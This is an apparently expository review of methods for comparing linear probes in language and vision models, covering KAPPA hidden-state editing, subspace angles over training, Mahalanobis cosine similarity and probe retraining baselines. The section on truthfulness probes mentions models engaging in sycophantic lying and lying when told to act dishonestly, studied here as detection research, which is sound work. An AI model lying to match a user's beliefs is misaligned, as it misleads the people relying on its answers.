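Park and colleagues also tested whether they could close the gap by editing hidden states. Their method, KAPPA (Knowledge-Aligned Prediction through Projection-based Adjustment), makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the output probe the same logits as the ground-truth probe had before the edit.

Let z_true and z_output be the two probes' logits for the original hidden state h, and let W be the output probe's weight matrix. The change must raise the output probe's logits by z_true − z_output. Any part of the change at right angles to the rows of W would make it longer without affecting those logits, so the shortest change is a combination of the rows, Wᵀa, for some list of numbers a. It must satisfy WWᵀa = z_true − z_output. Solving for a gives

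h′ = h + Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(z_true − z_output)

KAPPA leaves everything outside the output probe's readout subspace unchanged. Its formula requires linearly independent rows, and centred rows are always dependent because they add up to zero. KAPPA therefore uses the original weights, so the subspace it edits can have one more dimension than the subspace whose angles the researchers measured.

In the imaginary split network from the first section, the first entry of the hidden state gives the correct answer and the second gives the model's answer. If the hidden state is (2, −3, 5), the correct answer is yes but the model is about to answer no. KAPPA changes the state to (2, 2, 5), which copies the correct answer into the entry that the model uses.

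In the biased network, both probes read the first entry, but the model outputs yes whenever that entry is above −0.5 instead of 0. The output probe's score is 0.5 higher than the ground-truth probe's, so KAPPA subtracts 0.5 from the first entry. The model then answers every question correctly.

KAPPA corrects both networks, although the probes are orthogonal in one and parallel in the other. Its success is therefore not evidence that misaligned subspaces cause the errors.

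### What KAPPA achieves

In practice, the researchers multiply the ground-truth logits by a number α before copying them. They used α = 30 when editing one layer and α = 10 when editing three or six. The results, in per cent of questions answered correctly, were:

| Model and benchmark | No edit | One layer | Six layers | Ground-truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
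| Llama, BBQ questions on age | 59.9 | 73.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 32.6 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 60.6 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen, BBQ questions on age | 83.2 | 84.1 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 47.8 | 49.6 | 49.2 | 50.3 |

KAPPA's gains are large for Llama on TruthfulQA and BBQ and much smaller for Qwen. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, KAPPA did slightly worse than contrastive activation addition when it edited one layer, but better when it edited six. Contrastive activation addition, an older steering method that adds the same vector to the hidden state for every question, reached 61.1%.

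The edit moves the model towards the ground-truth probe's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. On GSM8K, the larger Qwen3 14B was 63.5% accurate without an edit, and its probe was 56.6% accurate. Editing one layer raised agreement with the probe from 63.5% to 73.8% but lowered the model's accuracy to 53.0%. So KAPPA helps where the probe is more accurate than the model, which explains its gains more simply than the angle between the subspaces does.

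The effect of raising α also suggests that the output probe's subspace only partly controls the answer. Multiplying all the logits by a positive number doesn't change which one is highest. If the model's answer depended only on the logits that the output probe reads, α = 1 would be enough to make the model choose the ground-truth probe's option. Yet on TruthfulQA, raising α from 30 to 80 increased Llama's agreement with the probe from 78.8% to 82.6%, and Qwen's from 64.0% to 68.3%.

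KAPPA's edit makes the output probe pick the ground-truth probe's option on every question. Qwen itself picked that option on only 64.0% of questions with α = 30, up from 61.8% before the edit. The output probe predicted Qwen's choice from unedited hidden states with more than 85% accuracy on validation questions, so its directions predict Qwen's answer much better than they control it. The answer may depend on other directions at that layer, or later layers may recover it from the hidden states of earlier tokens, which KAPPA doesn't edit.

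The directions that KAPPA does affect are not tied to particular answer symbols. Probes trained on TruthfulQA questions with four numbered options raised Llama's agreement by 5.72 percentage points on BBQ's age questions, which had three lettered options. Transfer between less similar benchmarks was often poor. KAPPA also raised Qwen's accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA questions asked without options, but lowered it from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K.

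KAPPA edits the output probe's subspace, while El-Shangiti and colleagues edit along the ground-truth probe's directions. Both edits changed models' answers, so an answer can depend partly on either kind of direction. Neither study makes edits of equal length in both subspaces of the same model, so it is unclear which kind affects the answer more.

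## Linguistic tasks compared over a language model's training

The counting and multiple-choice studies compare probes in fully trained networks. Earlier, in 2023, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues treated probe weights as subspaces to track how a language model learns to represent grammar and meaning during training. Their probes came from different datasets, training stages and sometimes networks, so some of the angles between their subspaces are much easier to interpret than others.

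### Nine tasks and 290 networks

MultiBERTs is a collection of networks trained in the same way as BERT, an early transformer language model, but from different random seeds. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used five seeds, each with 29 saved copies, or checkpoints, running up to 2 million training steps. The earliest checkpoint of a trained network was from step 20,000, when performance on many tasks had already settled, so they repeated the early part of training and saved 29 more checkpoints per seed. This gave them 290 networks in total.

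They trained a probe for each of nine tasks on every network, or 2,610 probes in all:

| Task | What the probe predicts for each token | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic tags | Category of meaning | 69 |
| Parts of speech | Noun, verb and so on, in fine detail | 51 |
| Dependencies | Grammatical relation to the word it depends on | 36 |
| Named entities | Whether it belongs to a name, and what kind | 18 kinds of name |
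| Topic | Which mailing list the message came from | 20 |
| Inference | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 3 |
| Sentiment | Whether the film review is positive | 2 |
| Coreference | Whether it refers to the same thing as another expression | 2 |
| Question answering | Whether it is part of the answer | 2 |

The probes' training objective, codelength, comes from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020). Codelength is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs, including the bits that describe the probe and the bits that correct its predictions. Minimising codelength keeps a weight away from zero only if the weight saves more bits in corrections than it takes to describe.

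Like an L2 penalty, this objective discourages the softmax shift, because describing a vector common to every row takes extra bits without improving the predictions.

### Two different problems with activation SVCCA

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues rejected activation SVCCA because it requires both sets of activations to come from the same inputs. They used news reports and magazine articles for their part-of-speech probe, but film reviews for their sentiment probe.

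El-Shangiti and colleagues had the opposite problem, because activations from the same pictures and layer are identical whatever the labels. Using the same text for every linguistic task would only replace the first problem with this one. Three of the nine tasks already have it, because the part-of-speech, named-entity and coreference labels all come from one collection of texts.

Neither problem arises when comparing two networks, or two checkpoints of one network, on the same text. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) compared a small recurrent language model throughout its training with separate networks trained to predict tags. It ran both on the same Wikipedia articles and found that the language model learned parts of speech earlier than topic. However, activation SVCCA compares whole layers, while the angle between two probes concerns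 only the directions relevant to a task.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compare the probes' weights as in weight SVCCA, but they keep every dimension and convert the cosines to angles. This gives one angle for each dimension of the smaller subspace. They report a single figure per comparison and do not explain how they combine the angles.

### Subspaces keep moving after performance levels off

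Performance on most tasks improved fastest between steps 1,000 and 10,000. By step 10,000, the part-of-speech and topic probes had reached over 90% of their final F1 scores. The dependency and coreference probes took until about step 100,000, and the named-entity probe continued to improve after that.

During rapid learning, each task's subspace moved by about 45 degrees between consecutive checkpoints. By the end of training, these shifts had fallen to between 5 and 20 degrees. The subspaces therefore kept changing after performance had levelled off, so a probe's directions at one checkpoint may not match those in the fully trained model.

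The slowdown is greater than the difference in these angles, because checkpoints in the rapid phase are 1,000 steps apart, while the original MultiBERTs checkpoints are about 70,000 steps apart on average. The shift slows from 45 degrees in 1,000 steps to 20 degrees in about 70,000.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the same method to seven of these tasks in models that predict the next word. They used ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The shifts again grew early in training, levelled off and then fell, ending at around 20 degrees. Their size roughly followed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. Some of the slowdown may therefore come from the training schedule. In the BERT experiments, the link with the learning rate was looser, and subspaces sometimes moved further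 when the rate was low.

Some of each shift could also come from training a new probe at every checkpoint, since two probes trained on the same frozen network may differ. Neither paper measures this. The small angles late in training suggest that this effect was modest by then, unless every probe started from the same random weights, which would make the probes look more alike.

### Which tasks overlap

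The angle between two probes is more meaningful when both are trained on the same checkpoint, because they read the same network. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the part-of-speech and dependency subspaces were very similar. Coreference was close to both at first, perhaps because pronouns help with all three tasks. Named entities overlapped with parts of speech and semantic tags but less with dependencies. Question answering and inference also shared part of their subspaces, and sentiment later overlapped with both. Topic was more distinct and overlapped most with named entities and semantic tags.

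Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, because the tasks have different numbers of classes. If a probe with p dimensions is compared with a random subspace of q dimensions, where q is larger than p, the expected mean squared cosine is q/d, where d is the size of the hidden state (768 for BERT). For a sentiment probe, this is about 69/768, or 0.09, when the random subspace has as many dimensions as the semantic-tag probe, but only 3/768, or 0.004, when it has as many as the inference probe. Topic's overlap with semantic tags may therefore partly reflect the number of tags. The overlap between question answering, inference and sentiment is more convincing because those probes have only two or three classes each.

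The pattern was already present at step 0, before training. A probe can recognise individual words even in an untrained network, and the part-of-speech and coreference probes scored above 60% there. Early overlap may therefore come from words that matter to both tasks. The overlap grew between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and shrank towards the end of training. The number of classes stays the same throughout, so it cannot explain this change.

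Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that tasks share more information while the model is learning them fastest and become more specialised later. They suggest that training a model on several related tasks at once may therefore work best early on, but they did not test this.

### Each probe mixes layers

The interpretation of these overlaps is complicated by the probes' input. Instead of reading one layer, each probe learns a weighted average of the word embeddings and all 12 layers:

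h′ = α₀h₀ + α₁h₁ + … + α₁₂h₁₂

The probe then applies its weight matrix to h′. The angles depend only on the weight matrices, not on the layer weights α, so two probes with the same weight matrix have an angle of 0 degrees between them even if one reads only layer 4 and the other only layer 9.

One way to include the layer weights is to stack the 13 hidden states into a single list of 13 × 768 = 9,984 numbers. A direction w in the probe's weight matrix then becomes the longer direction (α₀w, α₁w, …, α₁₂w). The dot product of two such directions is the dot product of the layer weights times the dot product of the original directions. Each principal angle therefore has the cosine

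cosine from the weight matrices × cosine between the lists of layer weights

If one probe reads only layer 4 and the other reads only layer 9, the second cosine is 0 and the angle is 90 degrees. If the other probe instead averages layers 4 and 9 equally, the second cosine is 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees.

This correction may be too strict. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so a direction in layer 9 may still contain the information it contained in layer 4. The angles computed from the weight matrices can overstate how much two probes share, and the angles computed from the stacked layers can understate it.

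The layer weights changed during training. Between steps 100 and 1,000, every task relied mainly on the lower half of the network. The weights then shifted towards higher layers during the phase of rapid learning. By about step 500,000, the tasks relied on different layers, with grammatical tasks near the middle, topic lower down, and sentiment and inference higher up. This separation may partly explain the fall in overlap late in training, since the same information can lie along different directions in different layers.

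### Angles between separately trained networks

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also compared probes for the same task across networks. Their checkpoints started from the same random weights as the original MultiBERTs but trained on slightly different text. Where the two sets of checkpoints overlapped, the angles between probes were around 60 degrees. The angles were always above 80 degrees between networks that started from different random weights, even though these had trained on the same data. They conclude that the starting weights affect a network's representations more than small differences in the data do.

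The larger angles are weak evidence for this conclusion, because networks with different starting weights don't share coordinates. If someone swaps the first and second entries of a BERT model's hidden states at every layer, along with all the weights that read from or write to them, the network still gives the same output for every text. But a probe that read the direction (1, 0, 0, …) must now read (0, 1, 0, …) to get the same result. These directions are 90 degrees apart, even though the information and how the network uses it haven't changed.

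Two networks with different starting weights could therefore represent parts of speech the same way and still have nearly orthogonal probes. The other results fit this possibility, since performance and the layers each task used varied little between seeds. Networks with the same starting weights begin with the same coordinates, which may explain much of the difference between 60 and 80 degrees.

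An angle above 80 degrees is surprisingly large for tasks with many classes. The part-of-speech subspaces have 51 dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size in BERT's hidden space would have a mean angle of about 77 degrees. If the paper reports mean angles, the part-of-speech subspaces in different networks were further apart than random ones. This could be because the codelength objective favours probes that use few entries of the hidden state, and those entries may differ between networks. It is also possible that the paper reports something other than the mean.

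Activation SVCCA gives a fairer comparison here because it doesn't depend on which entries of the activation vectors hold the information. When Saphra and Lopez trained two language models with the same design and data but different starting weights, the SVCCA score between them rose to about 0.64. To focus on one task, researchers could project each network's activations onto the subspace of its own probe for that task before correlating them. This test would need a baseline, because two accurate probes for the same task would correlate to some extent regardless.

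van der Wal and colleagues avoid the coordinate problem by measuring angles only between consecutive checkpoints of the same run. They then compare how those angles change over time, and find similar patterns across seeds. They describe the representations as similar across seeds, but the angles support only the narrower claim that subspaces move by similar amounts at similar times.

### A distance probe's rows are arbitrary

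In 2020, Chi and colleagues used principal angles to compare probes for the grammar of 11 languages within a single network, multilingual BERT. This setting avoids several of the problems above. The sentences differed between languages, so activation SVCCA would again have had no matching rows, but all the probes shared the network's coordinates.

Their probes predict distances instead of classes. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced this method to test whether hidden states encode a sentence's parse tree, a diagram that connects each word to the word it depends on. In "old dogs bark", "old" depends on "dogs" and "dogs" depends on "bark", so "old" and "bark" are two links apart. The probe has a matrix B and predicts the distance between words i and j as

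distance = |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

where the bars denote length. Training adjusts B so that these predictions match the number of links in the tree.

Rotating the output of B does not change its length, so B and RB give the same predictions for every rotation R. Suppose B has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and two hidden states differ by (3, 4, 5). B maps this difference to (3, 4), so the predicted distance is 9 + 16 = 25. A quarter turn gives a probe with the rows (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). Its output is (4, −3), so the predicted distance is still 25. But each row is orthogonal to the row it replaced, so comparing the raw weights would give a cosine of 0.

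The usual case against comparing raw weights therefore applies fully to distance probes, because a row of B, unlike a row of a softmax probe, has no meaning of its own. The predictions depend only on the matrix A = BᵀB, since

(RB)ᵀ(RB) = BᵀRᵀRB = BᵀB

The matrix A also captures how strongly the probe stretches each direction, which principal angles do not measure. Two probes can read the same subspace but predict different distances because they stretch it differently. Comparing their A matrices directly would detect this difference and still not depend on the rotation.

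The mean angles between languages ranged from 54 degrees for French and Spanish to 62 degrees for Czech and Chinese. This range is narrow, but the order was informative because probes generally worked better on languages with closer subspaces, as the section on counting described. If the probes had 128 rows, as in one of the paper's other experiments, random subspaces of that size would have a mean angle of about 69 degrees.

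The languages look less alike by these angles than by the probes' performance. For each language, Chi and colleagues measured how much a probe trained on that language improved on simple baselines at reconstructing parse trees. On average, the best probe from a single other language achieved 62% of this improvement, and a single probe trained on all 11 languages achieved 88%. The difference may arise partly because the mean angle counts every dimension equally. Performance stopped improving at about 64 to 128 rows, so some dimensions of a larger probe may contribute little and differ between languages mainly because of noise.

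## Binary probes: including the spread of the data in the comparison

Plain angles between probe weights treat every direction in the hidden space alike, but hidden states vary far more along some directions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its hidden states from Llama-3.3-70B had 8,192 entries but an effective dimensionality below 100. A probe's weights along the directions with little variation hardly affect its answers but can largely determine its angle to another probe. The main alternative to weight SVCCA takes the spread of the data into account.

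### Orthogonal weights, similar scores

Two yes-or-no probes with weights w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −1) have a weight SVCCA score of 0 because their weights are at right angles. If the two entries of the hidden state are uncorrelated and average zero, with variances of 99 and 1, the first entry dominates both probes' scores. For example, the hidden state (10, 1) gives scores of 11 and 9, and (−10, 1) gives −9 and −11.

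The covariance between the scores is 99 − 1 = 98. Each score has a variance of 99 + 1 = 100, so the correlation is 98/100 = 0.98.

Two probes with similar weights can also have nearly uncorrelated scores. The weights (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. If the variances are now 1 for the first entry and 99 for the second, the covariance between the scores is 100 − 99 = 1 and each score has a variance of 100 + 99 = 199, so the correlation is 1/199, or about 0.005.

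In general, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which has the variance of each entry on its diagonal and the covariances between entries elsewhere. The correlation between two probes' scores is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) of the two weight vectors. The name comes from Mahalanobis distance, which uses the inverse of Σ to measure how far apart two data points are. MCS uses Σ itself because weights scale inversely with the data, so doubling a feature's values halves the weight needed to produce the same output.

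MCS can be negative, so it detects the sign flip that weight SVCCA misses when a model always answers yes-or-no questions wrongly.

### Probes with several outputs

CCA extends this comparison to probes with several logits by finding the combinations of each probe's logits that correlate most strongly over a dataset.

Any combination of a probe's logits has the form u·h plus a constant, where u is the same combination of the rows of W. The vector u therefore lies in the probe's readout subspace, and every vector in that subspace corresponds to some combination of logits. If v is a vector in the other probe's subspace, the correlation between u·h and v·h is

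uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

This has the form of a cosine, with uᵀΣv in place of the dot product u·v. The expression uᵀΣv is an inner product if uᵀΣu is positive for every non-zero u. Maximising the correlation then finds the two directions with the smallest angle under this inner product. CCA also requires each new combination to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same probe, so their directions are at right angles under this inner product. These steps define principal angles, so the canonical correlations between the logits are the cosines of the principal angles under this inner product.

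With G and O again containing orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the covariance-weighted version follows the same steps as weight SVCCA but replaces GᵀO with

M = (GᵀΣG)^(−1/2) GᵀΣO (OᵀΣO)^(−1/2)

If Σ is the identity matrix, hidden states vary equally in all directions and M reduces to GᵀO. Weight SVCCA then gives the canonical correlations of the logits, provided it keeps every direction of both subspaces. When each probe has one direction, M is a single number, the MCS.

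The function *subspacea*, available from MathWorks, computes principal angles and accepts a matrix that defines the inner product. Running CCA directly on the logits is often easier because it avoids estimating a covariance matrix with millions of entries. The rows of a softmax probe still need centring first.

Like weight SVCCA, CCA on logits ignores which logit belongs to which class, so it is still worth correlating the matching logits as well.

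### A higher chance level

Including the covariance raises the score that unrelated probes get. For two random directions in a space with many dimensions, the expected squared correlation between the scores is roughly 1/R, where R is the participation ratio:

R = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

These are the variances along the principal directions of the data, which are uncorrelated with each other. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) describes this ratio as a measure of effective dimensionality. If all d variances are equal, R = d, which gives the earlier chance level for k = 1.

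For hidden states with 8,192 entries and a participation ratio of 100, the root mean square correlation expected by chance is about 0.1, compared with 0.011 for the plain cosine. In the example with variances of 99 and 1, the participation ratio R is only 1.02. Almost any two probes on those hidden states would have strongly correlated scores, so we learn little about those two in particular from their correlation of 0.98.

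### Weights are filters

Neuroscientists faced a related problem when they interpreted the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) that a classifier may need large weights on measurements that contain no signal. In one of their examples, channel 1 records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. The best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting channel 2 removes the heartbeat.

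Haufe and colleagues call these weights a filter. They distinguish it from the pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel and is (1, 0) in this example. Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix gives the pattern, up to scale:

a = Σw

If the signal has a variance of 1 and the heartbeat a variance of 9, Σ has the rows (10, 9) and (9, 9). Multiplying Σ by the filter (1, −1) gives the pattern (1, 0). The numerator of MCS, w₁ᵀΣw₂, is therefore the dot product of one probe's filter, w₁, and the other probe's pattern, Σw₂.

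Different data can require different filters for the same signal. Suppose a second dataset has no heartbeat, so channel 2 is always zero. A probe trained there with an L2 penalty has weights (1, 0), because a weight on channel 2 would increase the penalty without changing the output. Its plain cosine with the first probe is 0.71.

On the quiet dataset, the two probes give identical scores, so their MCS is 1. On the dataset with the heartbeat, one probe outputs the signal and the other outputs the signal plus the heartbeat, so their MCS is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The probe trained with the heartbeat works on both datasets, but the other works well only on quiet data. The plain cosine can't show this asymmetry because it doesn't depend on the dataset.

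### Predicting how well probes transfer

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues used MCS to study probes that detect whether a statement is true. Their datasets covered five types of truth, such as empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds, and several kinds of lying, including sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's belief.

They trained a probe on one dataset and measured its AUROC on a second. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. They then trained a reference probe on the second dataset and computed the MCS between the two probes, using that dataset's covariance. A straight-line fit to MCS accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

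The sign of the similarity matters because an unsigned subspace score can't distinguish successful transfer from a reversed ranking. In one dataset, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements went against the instruction and counted as lies. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it mostly ranked those statements backwards.

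Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the finding to three language models and 24 datasets, of which ten concerned truthfulness, six gender classification and eight general language tasks. They used half of each target dataset to train the reference probe and estimate the covariance, and the other half to measure AUROC. The R² values for logistic probes at a middle layer were:

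| Model and datasets | MCS | Plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

At three other layers of the largest model, the R² for MCS on truthfulness was between 0.963 and 0.990.

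The covariances between entries were essential. When the researchers kept only the variance of each entry, R² fell from 0.980 to 0.438 on truthfulness and from 0.936 to 0.002 on general language tasks. Standardising the hidden states therefore cannot replace using the full covariance.

### Why the relationship is nearly linear

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte also derived the relationship mathematically. Their theorem assumes two equally common classes and a reference probe that reads the Fisher direction, which separates the classes best relative to the spread within them. This direction is Σ_within⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class averages and Σ_within is the average covariance within the classes.

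For any probe, let s be its signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a class. Let z be the signal-to-noise ratio of the reference probe, which is the highest possible. Then

MCS = (s/z) × √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

If the scores within each class also follow a normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For large z, the first formula approaches s/√(4 + s²), which gives:

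| Signal-to-noise ratio s | MCS | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Both measures rise quickly at first and then level off. Their curvature largely cancels when AUROC is plotted against MCS, so the plot is close to a straight line, with a slope of about 0.56 in the middle.

When z is large, the reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly. It gives nearly the same score to every example in a class, so its score is effectively the label. MCS therefore approaches the correlation between the other probe's score and the correct labels, which is s/√(4 + s²).

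This makes the high R² less surprising, because AUROC also measures how well the probe's scores match those labels. In the experiments, z was above 20 for every dataset, which implies a correlation of at least 0.995 between the Fisher direction's scores and the labels. The researchers calculated z on the examples used to find that direction, at most about 2,000 per dataset, so the classes would probably be less separated on new examples. But they also computed the covariance in MCS from the same examples. The experiment therefore comes close to checking a probe against the labels on one half of a dataset and then again on the other half.

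MCS with a trained reference probe also needs labelled data from the target dataset, as Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte acknowledge, and a researcher with such data could measure AUROC directly. The result is more useful for showing that the plain cosine can be a poor measure of how similarly two probes behave.

The relationship was weaker (R² = 0.79) for difference-of-means probes, whose weights are δ. These probes use the pattern as if it were the filter. In the heartbeat example, the class averages differ only in channel 1, so a difference-of-means probe has weights (1, 0) and leaves the heartbeat in its score. When such a probe is the reference, its score can be a poor substitute for the labels. In simulations, the R² across tasks also fell to 0.67 when the classes were poorly separated and to 0.84 when one class was much more common in some tasks.

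All of these tests used binary probes. The link between canonical correlations and principal angles holds for any number of classes, but the tests don't show whether canonical correlations would predict transfer for a nine-way counting probe.

### The choice of inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give a more general reason to question plain angles. A language model's logit for a word is λᵀγ, where λ is the final hidden state and γ is the word's row in the output layer. For any invertible matrix A, replacing γ with Aγ and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves every logit unchanged:

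((A⁻¹)ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λᵀγ

The training objective depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer the original angles between directions to the new ones.

They propose an inner product that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as whether a word is French or English and whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under their assumptions, one suitable choice is γᵀC⁻¹γ′, where C is the covariance of the output layer's rows across the vocabulary. This gives one inner product for the whole model, whereas MCS uses a different one for each dataset. Their conditions leave d numbers free, which they all set to 1 for simplicity, so other choices are possible. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also argues that the orthogonality they report appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't, so a right angle under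 this inner product is weak evidence that two concepts are separate.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify similarity measures by the changes of coordinates that leave them unchanged. CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear change, so the stretch that raised a weight SVCCA score from 0 to 0.98 in an earlier example does not affect the canonical correlations between logits. SVCCA's truncation step removes this invariance, so researchers who compare logits should keep every direction that affects the answer.

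Harvey and colleagues show that two common similarity measures for activations also differ in the choice of penalty. Given a target that assigns a number to each input, they find the best linear readout of the target from each of two layers, then measure how well the two readouts agree. They average this agreement over random, uncorrelated targets and normalise it. The result is CKA if the fit penalises the length of the weights, and the mean squared canonical correlation if it penalises the variance of the readout's output.

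With the first penalty, the best weights are proportional to the covariance between the hidden state and the target, which is a pattern, and with the second they are Σ⁻¹ times that covariance, which is a filter. CKA and CCA therefore average over many possible tasks, while comparing a ground-truth probe with an output probe involves two particular tasks on the same hidden states.

### Comparing ground-truth and output probes

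For that comparison, a covariance-weighted score can mostly reflect the model's accuracy. Suppose yes and no are equally common among both the correct answers and the model's answers, and the model is right 80% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of labels is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If each probe predicts its own labels almost perfectly and gives nearly the same score to every example in a class, their MCS will also be about 0.6, even if their weights are orthogonal.

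Researchers could remove this effect by correlating the scores separately within each group of questions that have the same correct answer and the same model answer. In the biased network from the first section, both probes compute the same score up to a constant, so the correlation within each group would be 1. In the split network, it would be 0 if the two entries varied independently within each group.

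Plain angles can be computed without data and depend less directly on the model's accuracy. They also show how editing a hidden state along one probe's direction would affect the other probe's score. But they include weights along directions in which hidden states hardly vary, and training may leave those weights very noisy.

A covariance-weighted score largely ignores that noise, but it applies only to the distribution of hidden states used to calculate it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes for sycophantic lying were less similar to probes for other types of truth in chat models than in their base models. Transfer was also worse, with an AUROC of 0.62 in the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.74 in the base version. If the similarity score includes the covariance, a difference in similarity between base and chat models could come from the probes' weights,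 the spread of the hidden states, or both. Recomputing both models' scores with the same covariance matrix would help separate these causes, as long as the models' hidden states still use comparable coordinates.

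## Vision transformer probes: how similar two trainings of one probe are

A low score between a ground-truth probe and an output probe can mean that the two labels lead training to different directions, or that training rarely finds the same directions twice, even for a single label. To separate these cases, the retraining baseline compares two probes trained for the same label with different random starting weights or different samples of data. If two ground-truth probes score 0.9 with each other, a score of 0.2 against an output probe suggests that the label matters, but if they score only 0.25, the 0.2 is little evidence of this because retraining alone lowers the score almost as much.

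Unlike the counting, multiple-choice and linguistic studies, a July 2026 study of self-supervised vision transformers reports this baseline, the similarity between two trainings of one probe. The section on SVCCA cited the same study for the upper limit on k.

### How many directions a geometry probe needs

A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and computes a hidden state for each patch at every layer. The study covered three self-supervised models, which learn from pictures without human labels. DINOv2 learns by self-distillation (matching the outputs of another copy of itself), MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and iBOT combines the two approaches. The researchers trained linear probes to predict geometry, such as how far away each part of a scene is or which way a surface faces.

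They then tested how many directions each probe needed:

1. Train the probe, freeze it and take the SVD of its weight matrix, W = UΣVᵀ. Here the columns of V are the directions in the hidden space.
2. Keep the k strongest directions, Vₖ.
3. Replace every hidden state h with its projection onto those directions, VₖVₖᵀh.
4. Run the frozen probe on the projections and measure its accuracy.

After the projection, the probe's logits are WVₖVₖᵀh plus the constants. WVₖVₖᵀ is W without its weaker directions, so projecting the hidden states is the same as truncating the probe. The experiment shows which directions the probe's predictions depend on, but not which ones the transformer uses, because the transformer's own computation doesn't change.

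In DINOv2, eight directions worked nearly as well as the whole probe up to layer 11, but clearly worse from about layer 12. In MAE, eight directions worked less well than the whole probe from the first layer. With 64 or 128 directions, the probes nearly matched their full accuracy at almost every layer of all three models.

The researchers also trained probes on four layers at once and calculated how much each layer contributed, in per cent:

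| Layer | DINOv2 | MAE | iBOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 26.9 |
| 12 | 35.8 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| 18 | 36.7 | 32.7 | 22.4 |
| 24 | 10.3 | 19.4 | 22.3 |

For each layer, their formula multiplies each direction's squared weights by the direction's squared singular value and adds up the results, which gives the sum of the squared entries of W for that layer. This sum depends on the scale of the hidden states, because a layer with values twice as large needs weights only half as large to have the same effect. Differences in scale could partly explain DINOv2's low figure for layer 24.

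### The strongest directions survive retraining

To check whether these directions depended on the random starting weights, the researchers trained the probes from three different sets of weights and compared their subspaces. For DINOv2, the similarity was above 0.93 for k up to 16. At k = 64 and above, similarity was low. They conclude that the strongest directions reflect a stable property of the model, while the weaker ones depend heavily on the starting weights.

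Whether two trainings of one probe look alike can therefore depend on k. Suppose the first 16 cosines average 0.95 and the next 48 average 0.2. The SVCCA score for the same two probes is then 0.95 at k = 16, but (16 × 0.95 + 48 × 0.2)/64, or about 0.39, at k = 64.

The figure of 0.93 doesn't carry over to a counting probe trained on 936 pictures, because that probe gets only one training example per picture. A geometry probe makes a prediction for every patch, so each picture supplies hundreds of examples. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, but a modest number of pictures can still cover every dimension of the hidden space.

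The test also varied only the starting weights. A probe with a convex loss and an L2 penalty has a single optimum, so it would score 1 on this test if training reached that optimum, however few examples it had. Training it on different pictures could still give a very different probe. The method does carry over, and so does the warning that a probe's weaker directions may be mostly noise.

### Why starting weights can remain after training

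The gradient for each row of a softmax probe is a multiple of h, so plain gradient descent only adds multiples of training examples to a row. If a direction is orthogonal to all the training examples, the row's component along it stays at its initial value.

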